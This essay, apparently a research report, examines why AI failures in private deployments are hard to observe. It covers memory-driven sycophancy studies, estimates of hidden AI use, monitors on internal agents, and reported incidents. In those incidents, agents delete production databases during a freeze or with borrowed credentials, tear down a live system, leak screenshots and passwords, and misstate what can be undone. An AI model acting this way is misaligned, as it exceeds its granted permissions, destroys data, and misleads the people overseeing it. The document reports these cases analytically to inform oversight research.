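| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
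| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

Someone who tested Gemini 2.5 Pro in a fresh account would have badly underestimated how sycophantic it was toward people with a memory profile. The profile had a larger effect than the full history it was drawn from, possibly because it came with an instruction to personalize the answer. Filling the context with unrelated synthetic chats also made Llama 4 Scout 15 points more sycophantic and Gemini 9 points more, so knowledge of the user isn't the whole explanation.

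Jain and colleagues had to build their own memory profiles because companies do not offer their chatbots' memory features through the interface researchers use. Their results may therefore differ from what ChatGPT or Gemini users experience.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested 18 models on invented users with between 4 and 16 stored memories. Irrelevant memories distorted the median model's answers in 53% of the cases designed to test this, and the median model deferred to the user's stored beliefs in about 97% of the cases designed to test that. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rates, at 4% and 59%.

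The researchers searched for cases that made models fail, and they counted a case as a failure if any one of three answers was bad, so these figures are not everyday failure rates. If every answer had the same independent chance of being bad, a 53% failure rate would mean about 22% of individual answers were bad. But memory contributed to the failures. When the researchers gave the models memories from unrelated cases instead, distorted answers became 2 to 12 times less common.

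Filtering memories more strictly can reduce some failures but increase others. The strictest filter Pulipaka and colleagues tested passed on only memories that closely matched the question. It cut distortion from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but the models failed in 97% of the cases where they needed a memory to answer well, up from 20%.

### What happens as memories build up

An assistant's behavior can also change over months of use, even if its developer never updates the model. This is hard to measure because the work changes too. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent with memory on an archive from the energy company Enron. Its violations, such as revealing private information, accumulated as the emails became more sensitive, but so did those of an agent without memory.

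To separate the two effects, the researchers built up an agent's memory by replaying part of a stream of routine office work, with nobody attacking the agent. They then froze the memory and asked 40 questions, repeating the process with longer and longer stretches of the stream and the same questions each time. They counted a failure only if the agent answered safely without memory and the unsafe content came from something it had stored.

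Failure rates generally rose as the memory grew. In simulations of a medical practice and a university office, they reached about 30% to 50% for systems that searched their whole history, but stayed around 10% to 20% for a system that favored recent events. Al-Tawaha and colleagues chose questions that had caused trouble in a pilot, so the upward trend matters more than the exact rates. Randomly chosen questions showed the same trend at lower rates.

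In one failure, a memory system processed emails about severance pay of £15,000 for one employee and £25,000 for another, and summarized the two amounts as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in none of the emails.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "semantic drift" for stored knowledge that moves away from the truth, often because software keeps summarizing its own summaries. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how such rewriting affects performance. GPT-5.4 solved 19 puzzles without memory. The researchers then had it write lessons from the correct solutions and revise them after each puzzle. With those lessons in memory, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote the lessons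 in one pass from all the solutions, it solved every puzzle.

The fall from 100% probably overstates the damage, because a model can solve a puzzle once and fail it the next time. In a larger test with ten runs, GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory and 38.5% after ten rounds of revision, which is still a large loss. These failures of competence don't show that the model became less honest or more willing to break rules.

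An agent can also carry a belief into a setting where the belief no longer holds. Tran, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this "false memory" in *Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave*. For example, an assistant used mostly for academic work may take "X" for a mathematical symbol when the user means the social network. Tran and colleagues found that monitoring answers alone often missed false memories. Their method reads the numbers inside the model before it answers, which users of a commercial chatbot cannot do.

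### Why other people cannot repeat the result

Behavior that depends on an AI's memory of one user is much harder for others to reproduce than that of Twitter's cropping tool, which strangers could check by uploading the same picture.

Suppose an assistant tells a woman to put all her savings into her brother's restaurant. It gives this advice 30% of the time when it uses its stored memories of her, but only 1% of the time when it uses its memories of most other people. She posts a screenshot, and 100 strangers each ask the same question once. On average, one of them gets the same advice, and there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that nobody does. If the assistant had used its memories of her each time, about 30 of them would have gotten the same advice on average.

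The strangers might reasonably conclude that she got an unlucky answer or faked the screenshot. They might also suspect that her assistant's memory caused the answer, but they can't check. They would have the same problem if she had used a bank's assistant, because nobody outside the bank has its system prompt.

She can ask again herself, but the service may store something from each attempt, so her tests can change the memory she is testing. Al-Tawaha and colleagues avoided this by freezing the agent's memory before asking their questions. She may also not know which old conversation matters. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) points out that one exchange can affect an assistant long after its context is gone.

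Sharing her old conversations might not be enough either. Zhang and colleagues found that the same experiences produced different memories depending on how the software grouped and ordered its updates. A stranger who loaded her whole history into a new account could end up with a different memory.

Outsiders can still check whether the general problem exists by writing invented memories into a system prompt, much as Pulipaka and colleagues did, and asking the question hundreds of times. If the model keeps recommending the restaurant to users who value family, the woman's story becomes more believable. Outsiders can also easily reproduce faults that barely depend on memory, as they could with GPT-4o's flattery.

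### Publishing prompts and exporting memories

Outsiders could run more of these checks if companies published their instructions and let users export their stored memories. In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major AI companies that published system prompts, according to TechYes' *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. Outsiders who have the old and new versions of a prompt can run the same model on both and see what the change did.

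*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) notes that Grok's instructions were already public in July. Their publication gave people a plausible explanation almost immediately but did not prevent the episode. xAI later said that a code update had brought back old instructions. If so, the published instructions may have pointed people to the wrong change. Others can use a published prompt to reproduce a result only if it matches what the model received. The prompts developers publish also leave out the instructions that deployers add, which may contain business secrets.

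An exported memory would help most where the service pastes a list of statements into the prompt. The woman could post her list, and strangers could remove one statement at a time until the bad advice stopped. If the service instead searches a larger store, they would also need to know which memories it retrieved for her question. Jain and colleagues suggest that chatbots show users which memory details they used in each response.

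Many people would not want to publish what a chatbot has stored about their health, money or relationships. The woman could delete the private statements first, but one of them might be the reason the assistant told her to invest. She would have to ask the question repeatedly with the shortened list, and post the list only if the assistant still gave the same advice.

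## How much AI use and action takes place in hidden settings

Tools, instructions and memory can change what a model does, so it matters how much AI use takes place in configurations that outsiders cannot try. The published figures measure users, conversations, actions, revenue or tokens (the small pieces of text that models process and developers charge for), but they do not show how much use takes place in those configurations.

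Most of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, which studies how people use Claude and filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the prospectus for selling its shares to the public, in October 2026. Claude is less of a consumer product than ChatGPT, so Anthropic's figures probably overstate how much AI use is hidden across the industry.

### Users and conversations

Most people who use AI use a public product. The market research firm Emarketer forecast that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4% Gemini and 5.4% Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* (2026). Agents have far fewer users. OpenAI's Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, about 1% of the number who used ChatGPT weekly in April 2025. Many Codex users are ordinary subscribers whose setup an outsider could reproduce.

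But people who use agents tend to use them a lot. Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Counting people gives each of these users the same weight as someone who asks a chatbot one question a week.

People also use chat for a great deal of work. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of Claude's use, Anthropic (2026) classed about 35% of weekday conversations and just under 50% of weekend conversations as personal. The conversations came from ordinary chat and from Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks. A lawyer who pastes a contract into the public chatbot is doing confidential work, but anyone can test the chatbot in the same configuration.

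The Decoder (2026) reported that some coding work was shifting from the Claude website to the API, the interface through which other software calls a model. Claude Code made up a growing share of API traffic. Coding was still the most common use of the website in February 2026, at 35%.

### Revenue

Most of Anthropic's business looks private when measured by revenue. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and most of its revenue comes from businesses that pay per token, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September. Five customers, whom Anthropic did not name, supplied roughly a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year (Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), *Seven numbers that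 explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*).

Some of that revenue comes from products the public can use. If a company puts a shopping assistant built on Claude on its website, Anthropic counts the company's payments as business revenue, but any visitor can probe the assistant. Free users generate no revenue, however much they chat.

Anthropic's research also covers only part of its business traffic. The Economic Index includes API requests that reach Anthropic directly, but not those from customers who buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Sales through these three companies brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to Alba, Torrence and Day (2026, *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*). These customers may use Claude differently from those who buy directly, and the Index would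 not show the difference.

In the business traffic that Anthropic's data covers, 77% of use involved automation, often complete delegation of a task, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025). In November 2025, by contrast, Anthropic found that people worked back and forth with Claude in just over half of conversations on its website. Collaborative use had risen slightly in both settings by February 2026, according to Anthropic (2026).

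### What agents do

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy comes closer to measuring what agents do. Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls made in late 2025 and early 2026, and reported three results relevant to how much damage agents could do.

| What Claude judged | Share of tool calls | Why the true share may differ |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required approval | 80% | Customers may have safeguards that Anthropic cannot see |
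| A person was involved in some way | 73% | Claude sometimes saw a person where there was none, but some customers may review the work later |
| The action was irreversible | 0.8% | Some of the actions may have been simulations |

The 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 actions in the sample. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, which is usually harmless. A reversible mistake can still do a lot of damage if nobody notices it for a month.

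Sampling by tool call gives extra weight to long jobs. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the calls, partly because a coding agent may edit the same files repeatedly. Suppose a coding agent makes 99 reversible edits and then publishes the result, while a customer service agent looks up one order and sends one email. If publishing and emailing both count as irreversible, then 1% of the coding agent's calls are irreversible, compared with 50% of the customer service agent's. The overall figure of 0.8% is therefore a poor guide to how often any particular company's agent takes irreversible actions.

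The study also suggests that most agent work comes in short bursts. The median turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January.

### Inside Anthropic

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions these agents made that month. A monitor that checks each action before it is carried out blocked one in 47,000, more than 21,000 in total.

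The rate of blocked actions could be higher or lower than the rate of harmful ones, because the monitor may stop harmless actions and let harmful ones through. A second system looks at activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of those, or one in 2,000, reach a person.

Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that Anthropic based this estimate on internal records, including Slack messages, and that no area it measured was fully autonomous. The 26% is a share of work, so it cannot be compared directly with a share of tool calls or tokens.

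A study of its own workforce that Anthropic published in October found that agents' working hours overtook employees' in March 2026, and that by August the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. The Russian technology site ixbt.com cautions in *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) that these hours measure computing and tool use, which may or may not have produced useful work.

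Spending on computing gives only a loose upper limit on internal use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.9 billion of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Serving paying customers cost $2.4 billion, and free access cost at most $640 million. But much of the $5.9 billion paid for training models, and a model in training is not necessarily doing work for the company. Anthropic's published accounts do not separate training from internal use.

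### Why the measures disagree

An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose 1,000 people use AI on the same day. Of these, 990 each send ten messages of 1,000 tokens to a free chatbot. The other ten each give their company's private agent one task, which takes 200 tool calls at 5,000 tokens a call.

| Measure | Public | Hidden | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 990 | 10 | 1% |
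| Messages written by people | 9,900 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Tokens | 9.9 million | 10 million | 50% |
| Tool calls | 0 | 2,000 | 100% |
| Revenue | $0 | Whatever the company pays | 100% |

All the rows describe the same day, but people who think public use reveals most of what matters can cite the first two, and people who worry about hidden use can cite the last three.

Real token counts also vary widely. Among work conversations in the June Economic Index, those that built an app used more than three times the median number of tokens, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. Building an app therefore used at least 15 times as many tokens as an explanation.

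These figures do not measure harm, since a million tokens might produce a long, harmless report while a short command could delete a customer's records.

### From a share of use to a share of harm

Suppose a share h of all interactions takes place in hidden settings, and a hidden interaction has k times the expected harm of a public one. Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity.

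Call the total number of interactions N and the expected harm of a public one d. The hidden interactions then carry hN × kd of expected harm, and the public ones carry (1 − h)N × d. N and d cancel, so the hidden share of expected harm is

hk / (hk + 1 − h)

If h is 10%, hidden settings account for about 18% of the expected harm when k is 2 and about 85% when k is 50. These and the other inputs in the table are illustrative.

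| Share of interactions that are hidden (h) | k = 0.5 | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 2% | 9% | 34% |
| 10% | 5% | 18% | 53% | 85% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 91% | 98% |

Hidden settings account for most of the expected harm once k exceeds (1 − h)/h. That threshold is 99 when h is 1%, 9 when h is 10%, and 1 when h is 50%.

The value of h depends on what one counts, and k changes with it. In the example of the 1,000 people, suppose the chatbot and the company's agent cause equal expected harm. Then k is 99 if one counts people, but about 1 if one counts tokens. Both counts give the right answer, 50%. It is a mistake to combine a small h from a count of people with a small k meant for tokens.

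Developers and cloud providers have the records to estimate h fairly well for any unit. Estimating k would require measuring harm the same way in public and hidden settings, which nobody has done, so the disagreement about hidden use is mostly about k.

The value of k is the failure rate of hidden interactions relative to public ones, multiplied by the relative damage per failure. In the earlier comparison of a public product with a laboratory's internal agent, the agent failed a thousandth as often, but each failure did 100,000 times as much damage, so k was 100. Because k can be high even when failures are rare, reports that agents rarely misbehave do not show that k is low.

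Using a single k also obscures differences between hidden settings. Suppose 9.9% of interactions are in ordinary companies, where k is 2, and 0.1% are inside AI laboratories, where k is 1,000. The average k for hidden use is then about 12, and hidden settings account for 57% of the expected harm. The laboratories produce about five-sixths of the harm from hidden settings. Hidden use as a whole could therefore be risky even if office agents are fairly safe.

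### Reasons to expect a low k

Professionals supervise much of the hidden work. Most tool calls in Anthropic's study appeared to involve a person. Experienced users approved fewer actions in advance but interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, though experienced users may also give Claude harder tasks that need more correction.

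Claude also stops on its own to ask for clarification, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's October study found agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person.

Many business tasks are narrow. In November 2026, Anthropic published a report based on interviews with 58 business customers. Of 100 internal programs they had built with AI, 80 automated manual work and the rest replaced existing software, according to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており* (2026). In a separate survey, Anthropic found that 57% of organizations used agents for multi-stage work, but only 16% used them for processes that crossed teams. Anthropic sells agents, so it has no reason to understate those numbers.

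A narrow task limits the ways an agent can go wrong, but not necessarily the size of the loss. An agent that only pays invoices could still pay a million dollars to the wrong supplier.

The most neglected argument for a low k is that public chat may be more harmful than people assume, which would lower the ratio. At weekends, Claude's users turn more to emotional support, medical questions and investment advice, usually with no colleague to check the answers. ChatGPT needed no tools or permissions to endorse a user's decision to stop taking medication, which is more dangerous than anything a hidden agent that tidies spreadsheets is likely to do.

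### Reasons to expect a high k

People supervise AI agents less on complex tasks, where supervision would be most useful. In Anthropic's study, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

People also delegate more to an agent than to a chatbot for the same job. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had one human prompt. Across all sessions, Anthropic rated Claude's autonomy 0.37 points higher in Claude Code on a five-point scale. The gap was still 0.26 points when it compared only sessions that used Sonnet models, so the product seems to matter as well as the model.

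Anthropic argues in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that agents act with less human oversight and so have more room to misread what users want.

Permissions add to this because a small number of actions can carry most of the risk. If each of the 0.8% of tool calls that were irreversible carried 1,000 times the expected harm of a reversible one, the same formula would assign them 89% of the expected harm from tool calls. The factor of 1,000 is a guess, but if it is even roughly right, we can infer little about k from the fact that 99.2% of tool calls were reversible.

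The actions in the sample included retrieving patients' medical records, deploying fixes to live web applications and trading cryptocurrency. Anthropic suspected that many of the riskiest actions were security tests, so they are better evidence of what customers connect agents to than of what goes wrong.

At scale, one fault can do a lot of damage. A thousand people who get bad advice from a chatbot may notice, ignore it or ask somebody else. A company's agent can make the same error in a thousand accounts overnight, with the same instructions and permissions each time. The case for a high k assumes that nobody checks before this happens, and whether that is true depends on the company.

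Supervisors also have limited time. In some Anthropic teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could have taken more than half the working week. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* (2026) quotes an engineer who described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention." Agents look well supervised when they wait for people, but they may be waiting partly because people cannot keep up. Those people could clear the backlog by approving things without reading them.

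Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). These customers probably include other AI companies training models on Claude's answers, which is more a commercial problem for Anthropic than a danger to the public. Still, the estimate is a reason not to assume that paying customers use a model as its developer intended.

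The first risk Anthropic lists in its prospectus is that its models have behaved in unintended ways, "including by taking harmful actions that no user or third party directed." Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so listing this risk first is only weak evidence about how large k is.

### What it would take to measure k

To estimate k well, reviewers would have to take random samples of completed tasks from public chat, company agents and laboratory agents, and judge them all by the same definition of harm. Counting reported incidents wouldn't work, because public and private failures come to people's attention in such different ways.

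The samples would have to be large. If one task in 10,000 causes harm, reviewers would need about a million tasks from each setting to find around 100 harmful ones, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of about 10% of its value. They could review fewer tasks by oversampling irreversible actions and correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

Someone would also have to work out how much harm each failure caused. For a company's agent, that means combining the developer's records with the deployer's. Harm from public chat is also hard to measure, because a developer rarely learns whether a user followed bad medical advice. Counting company losses carefully but missing harm to individual users would make the estimate of k too high.

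Anthropic holds most of the necessary information about laboratory agents. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data comparable to that of its employees. Those evaluators could count the harmful decisions that the monitors missed in a random sample of the billion made each month.

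Even complete records could miss the rarest disasters. Suppose each decision by an internal agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a $10 billion loss, for an expected harm of $10. If a public interaction has an expected harm of one cent, the expected harm of an internal decision is 1,000 times greater (k = 1,000). Yet there is a 37% chance that a billion internal decisions would cause no losses, and anyone who examined the records would find nothing wrong.

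## How failures in company deployments become known

Outsiders need a company's records partly because its serious failures don't always become public. Since mid-2025, the public has learned of deleted databases, a cloud outage and thousands of leaked screenshots, all involving agents working inside companies. Each of these failures became known because somebody noticed it and had a reason to talk about it.

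### Founders who posted

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software on request. The agent deleted the live database during a "code and action freeze", when nothing in the system was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

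Lemkin discovered the loss himself and posted about it on X on July 18. According to Tom's Hardware, he also posted his chat with the agent, and Replit's chief executive responded. The agent had told Lemkin it could not undo the deletion, and he seems to have believed it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reverses database changes. According to the blogger Vanlightly, Lemkin eventually recovered his data with the rollback, so the lasting damage was much smaller than the first headlines suggested.

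PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. On April 24, 2026, its coding agent, Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds with a single request to its cloud provider. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that customers lost reservations, and that some could not find records for people arriving to collect their cars.

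Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described on X how an AI agent deleted the company's production database. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials during a routine task and used an access token it found elsewhere in the system. Reports disagree about how well the company recovered. Geo News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company* says PocketOS got its data back two days later, while The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* says it restored a partial backup with significant gaps.

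Both men ran their own businesses, so they could tell the story without an employer's permission. Crane's customers would have noticed the missing reservations even if he had said nothing, but they would not have known that an agent was responsible.

Both agents also wrote apologetic explanations, which the press widely treated as confessions. These explanations are poor evidence of what caused the deletions, because a model asked to account for an earlier action writes something plausible, which may not be true. Replit's agent had also been wrong about a much simpler question, whether the data was gone.

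### A leak from inside Amazon

Customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, could see an outage in mid-December 2025 but not its cause. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, to make certain changes to a system customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate" the system, which caused a 13-hour interruption, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

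Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. The public learned of Kiro's role two months later, after four unnamed people spoke to the Financial Times.

Amazon blamed the outage on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI" and called the event extremely limited, in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. It also told the Financial Times that AI tools were involved by coincidence, because any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. Gizmodo agreed that a person could have made this mistake, but pointed out that an AI agent had made it.

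Amazon's account and the leaked one differ more on the cause than on the facts. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, and the leaked account includes the overly wide permissions. The Decoder also reports that the tools had the same level of access as an operator, and that AWS began requiring a second person to review such changes only after the incidents. Outsiders would need the internal report to judge how much each factor mattered.

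People can also wrongly blame an AI agent for a failure. In November 2026, an outage cut off email for more than 450 million Microsoft 365 users, and failures at other large organizations followed within days. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days* reported that social media users quickly blamed cyberattacks and rogue AI. Microsoft traced its own outage to an earlier network capacity upgrade, Nickelsburg reported in *As Microsoft services return online, company says outage wasn't caused by AI*. In both the Amazon and Microsoft outages, customers noticed the failure immediately but depended on insiders to learn the cause.

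### Security firms that went looking

On September 29, 2026, the security firm Glow announced that coding agents had published more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organizations on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The organizations apparently did not know this had happened. Glow's *PixelLeak* says they included a frontier AI laboratory and a Fortune 500 travel company, but does not name them.

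The developers had given their agents the ordinary job of fixing something on a screen and showing the result to the colleagues who review changes. Until September, GitHub's command-line tool could not attach images to a proposed change, so some agents created public repositories, collections of files that anyone can open, and put the screenshots there.

At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, an AI coding agent posted screenshots of billing records for a utility company to public GitHub. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026), the security team missed them because the agent ran on an employee's laptop and posted to that employee's personal account. The images were still online when Glow contacted the company.

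At another company, a software vendor, more than a dozen agents saved the method as a reusable skill within a week. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, some of which showed features weeks or months from release. According to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026), these uploads began in early July, almost three months before Glow published its findings.

Mynavi News also points out that Glow did not explain how it found or counted the images, or say whether anyone else had taken them. The scale of the exposure is therefore one firm's estimate, and the harm is unknown. Glow sells security products for companies that use AI, so it gains from the publicity, which is a reason to want its count checked. However, it made the basic finding easy to test by repeating it in its own laboratory.

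Many of the cases that reach the press this way do so because someone has a commercial interest in publicizing them. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It instead collected all the settings on the computer and leaked live passwords. The report came from a company that sells monitoring, and nobody named the victim.

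An even vaguer claim concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's files and email. In a popular fictional TikTok sketch, an employee asks Copilot to help with her performance goals and learns that she is about to lose her job. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, explains that Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, though that can be a lot.

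Michael Bargury, co-founder of the AI security firm Zenity, said his industry had seen "many cases" of agents revealing important information to employees who should not have had it. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* quotes him but identifies none of the cases. The article also mentions a flaw that let Copilot summarize emails labeled confidential in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, despite rules meant to prevent it. Microsoft has acknowledged and fixed the flaw.

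Bargury may well be right, but outsiders cannot examine a case with no identified company, date or witness. His clients have little reason to let him name them, and an employee who accidentally finds a layoff plan may prefer not to explain how.

### Lawsuits and regulators

None of these failures first became public through a regulator or a court. Crane said PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but he had already made the failure public himself.

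The clearest lawsuit over an agent's conduct involves a product that anyone can use. Amazon objected that Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself as an agent, and sued Perplexity in 2025. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) cites the case as part of a wider dispute over how agents may behave on other companies' websites. Amazon had an advantage most outsiders lack, because the agent was visiting Amazon's own site.

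People are less likely to sue over an agent that works only on its owner's internal files, since those it harms may never learn that it exists. But a lawsuit, unlike a post on X, can lead a court to order the company to hand over its logs.

### Could a chatbot user have found these faults?

In all four main cases, the deployment was private but the agent was for sale. Customers could therefore have run the agent on a test project, and what they could have learned that way is a separate question from what someone could have learned from a chatbot.

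| Case | How it became public | What a chatbot user could have found | What a customer with the same agent could have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The user posted | That a model may be wrong about what it can undo | That the agent may change things during a freeze |
| PocketOS | The founder posted | Perhaps a habit of guessing instead of checking | That the agent may use credentials nobody gave it for the task |
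| Kiro | Employees or other insiders talked to the press | Very little | That the agent may replace a system instead of repairing it |
| PixelLeak | A security firm searched public pages | Perhaps a suggestion to host the images publicly | The same behavior, as Glow demonstrated |

Chatbot users could at most have noticed related behavior, since a chatbot had no database to delete. Many people knew by 2025 that language models make confident mistakes, but Lemkin could not have predicted from that what Replit's agent would do to his records.

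Outsiders may be able to reproduce some failures that they cannot observe inside companies. Glow gave Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5, a test version of the game Minesweeper and asked for a fix with screenshots. The agent could not attach the images from the private repository, so it created a public one. Any subscriber could have run this test without access to any company's files.

But a subscriber would have had to think of running this test. The request looks harmless, and the result matters only when the screenshot contains something private. Hundreds of organizations accidentally ran what amounted to the same test, and their security teams missed the result. Customers sharing odd behavior from their own agents might have caught the problem earlier if the developers had been checking where their agents put the screenshots.

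The test also could not have revealed how many organizations were affected or what their screenshots showed. Glow learned this from the leaked screenshots, which happened to be on the open web. If the agents had sent them to the wrong colleague instead, no outsider could have found them.

### Were the permissions to blame?

Amazon's defense in the Kiro case also applies to PocketOS. The access token at PocketOS had no limits on what it could do, and the cloud provider carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. One could reasonably argue that these companies left their systems without adequate safeguards, and that a tired employee or a faulty script would eventually have done the same damage.

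An agent causes damage only when it attempts something harmful and has permissions that let the attempt succeed. Suppose an agent tries to delete something important in one task out of 10,000. If nothing stops it, the company loses data once in every 10,000 tasks. If access controls stop 99% of attempts, the company loses data once in every million tasks, even though the agent tries to delete things just as often.

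So Amazon could be right that correct access controls would have prevented the outage, even if Gizmodo is also right that the agent's choice caused it. Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment is consistent with this, since blocking forbidden actions reduced leaks without detectably reducing the number of attempts. For his own industry, Crane concluded that instructions in a system prompt are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the real protection has to be in the infrastructure.

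PixelLeak is harder to blame on permissions. Developers need to create repositories and sometimes have good reasons to make them public. The agents used this legitimate permission badly, whereas an employee with the same access would usually realize that a customer's billing records do not belong in a public repository. Glow mainly advises configuring agents so that they cannot work unattended, which brings back a person's judgment but loses some of the time the agents were supposed to save.

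Giving an agent wide permissions is not always careless. Companies use agents on live systems to make changes, and the access an agent needs to repair a database is often enough to damage it.

Blaming a failure on permissions hardly makes it easier for the public to scrutinize. Outsiders can at least look for signs of bad model behavior in the versions they can use, but testing the model will not reveal that a token had too much access, which only the deployer can check.

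### What the makers of agents publish

Outsiders would depend less on leaks and posts if the companies that sell agents published how they test them. The AI Agent Index examined whether companies had done so for 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025. Staufer and colleagues chose the 30 from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to be publicly available, work with little human oversight, handle general tasks, and have either a large audience or a major developer.

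The final list contained 12 chat products with tools (such as Claude Code), five browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms (such as Microsoft Copilot Studio). The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each, using public documents and correspondence with the developers. They did not test the agents.

Eight of the 45 items concerned safety, which makes 240 entries across the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of those entries.

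| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat products with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

The agents built for companies were the least documented. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. The Index found no information about outside testing for 23 agents and documented such testing for only three: Claude, ChatGPT and OpenAI's Codex.

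Only four agents had their own system card, a document describing how the developer tested the product. Developers reported capability test results for nine agents. Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety items, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information on one.

A company may test its agent thoroughly and keep the results private, so a blank entry in the Index does not prove that no testing was done. Only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments when the researchers asked for corrections. The Index also leaves out what is known about the model inside each agent. Nearly all of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish a good deal about safety, but not about how a model behaves inside another company's agent.

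The seller of an enterprise platform cannot publish a complete account of how agents on it will behave, because customers build the final agents. HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, lets a business set up agents that update its records when something changes. HubSpot had a security firm attack the platform but published neither the method nor the results. The company cannot foresee every agent its customers will build, and customers have no way to inspect the model.

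The people who run an agent also can't always see what it does. For 12 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no way to monitor usage, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. For many enterprise agents, they could not tell whether customers can review individual runs. A deployer without such records may not notice a failure, let alone report it.

The Index excluded products that companies use only internally, and Staufer and colleagues say that systems inside AI laboratories remain much more opaque. The 30 agents it covered were among the best known on the market, so developers of smaller products may have published even less.

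### Why the known cases cannot give a rate

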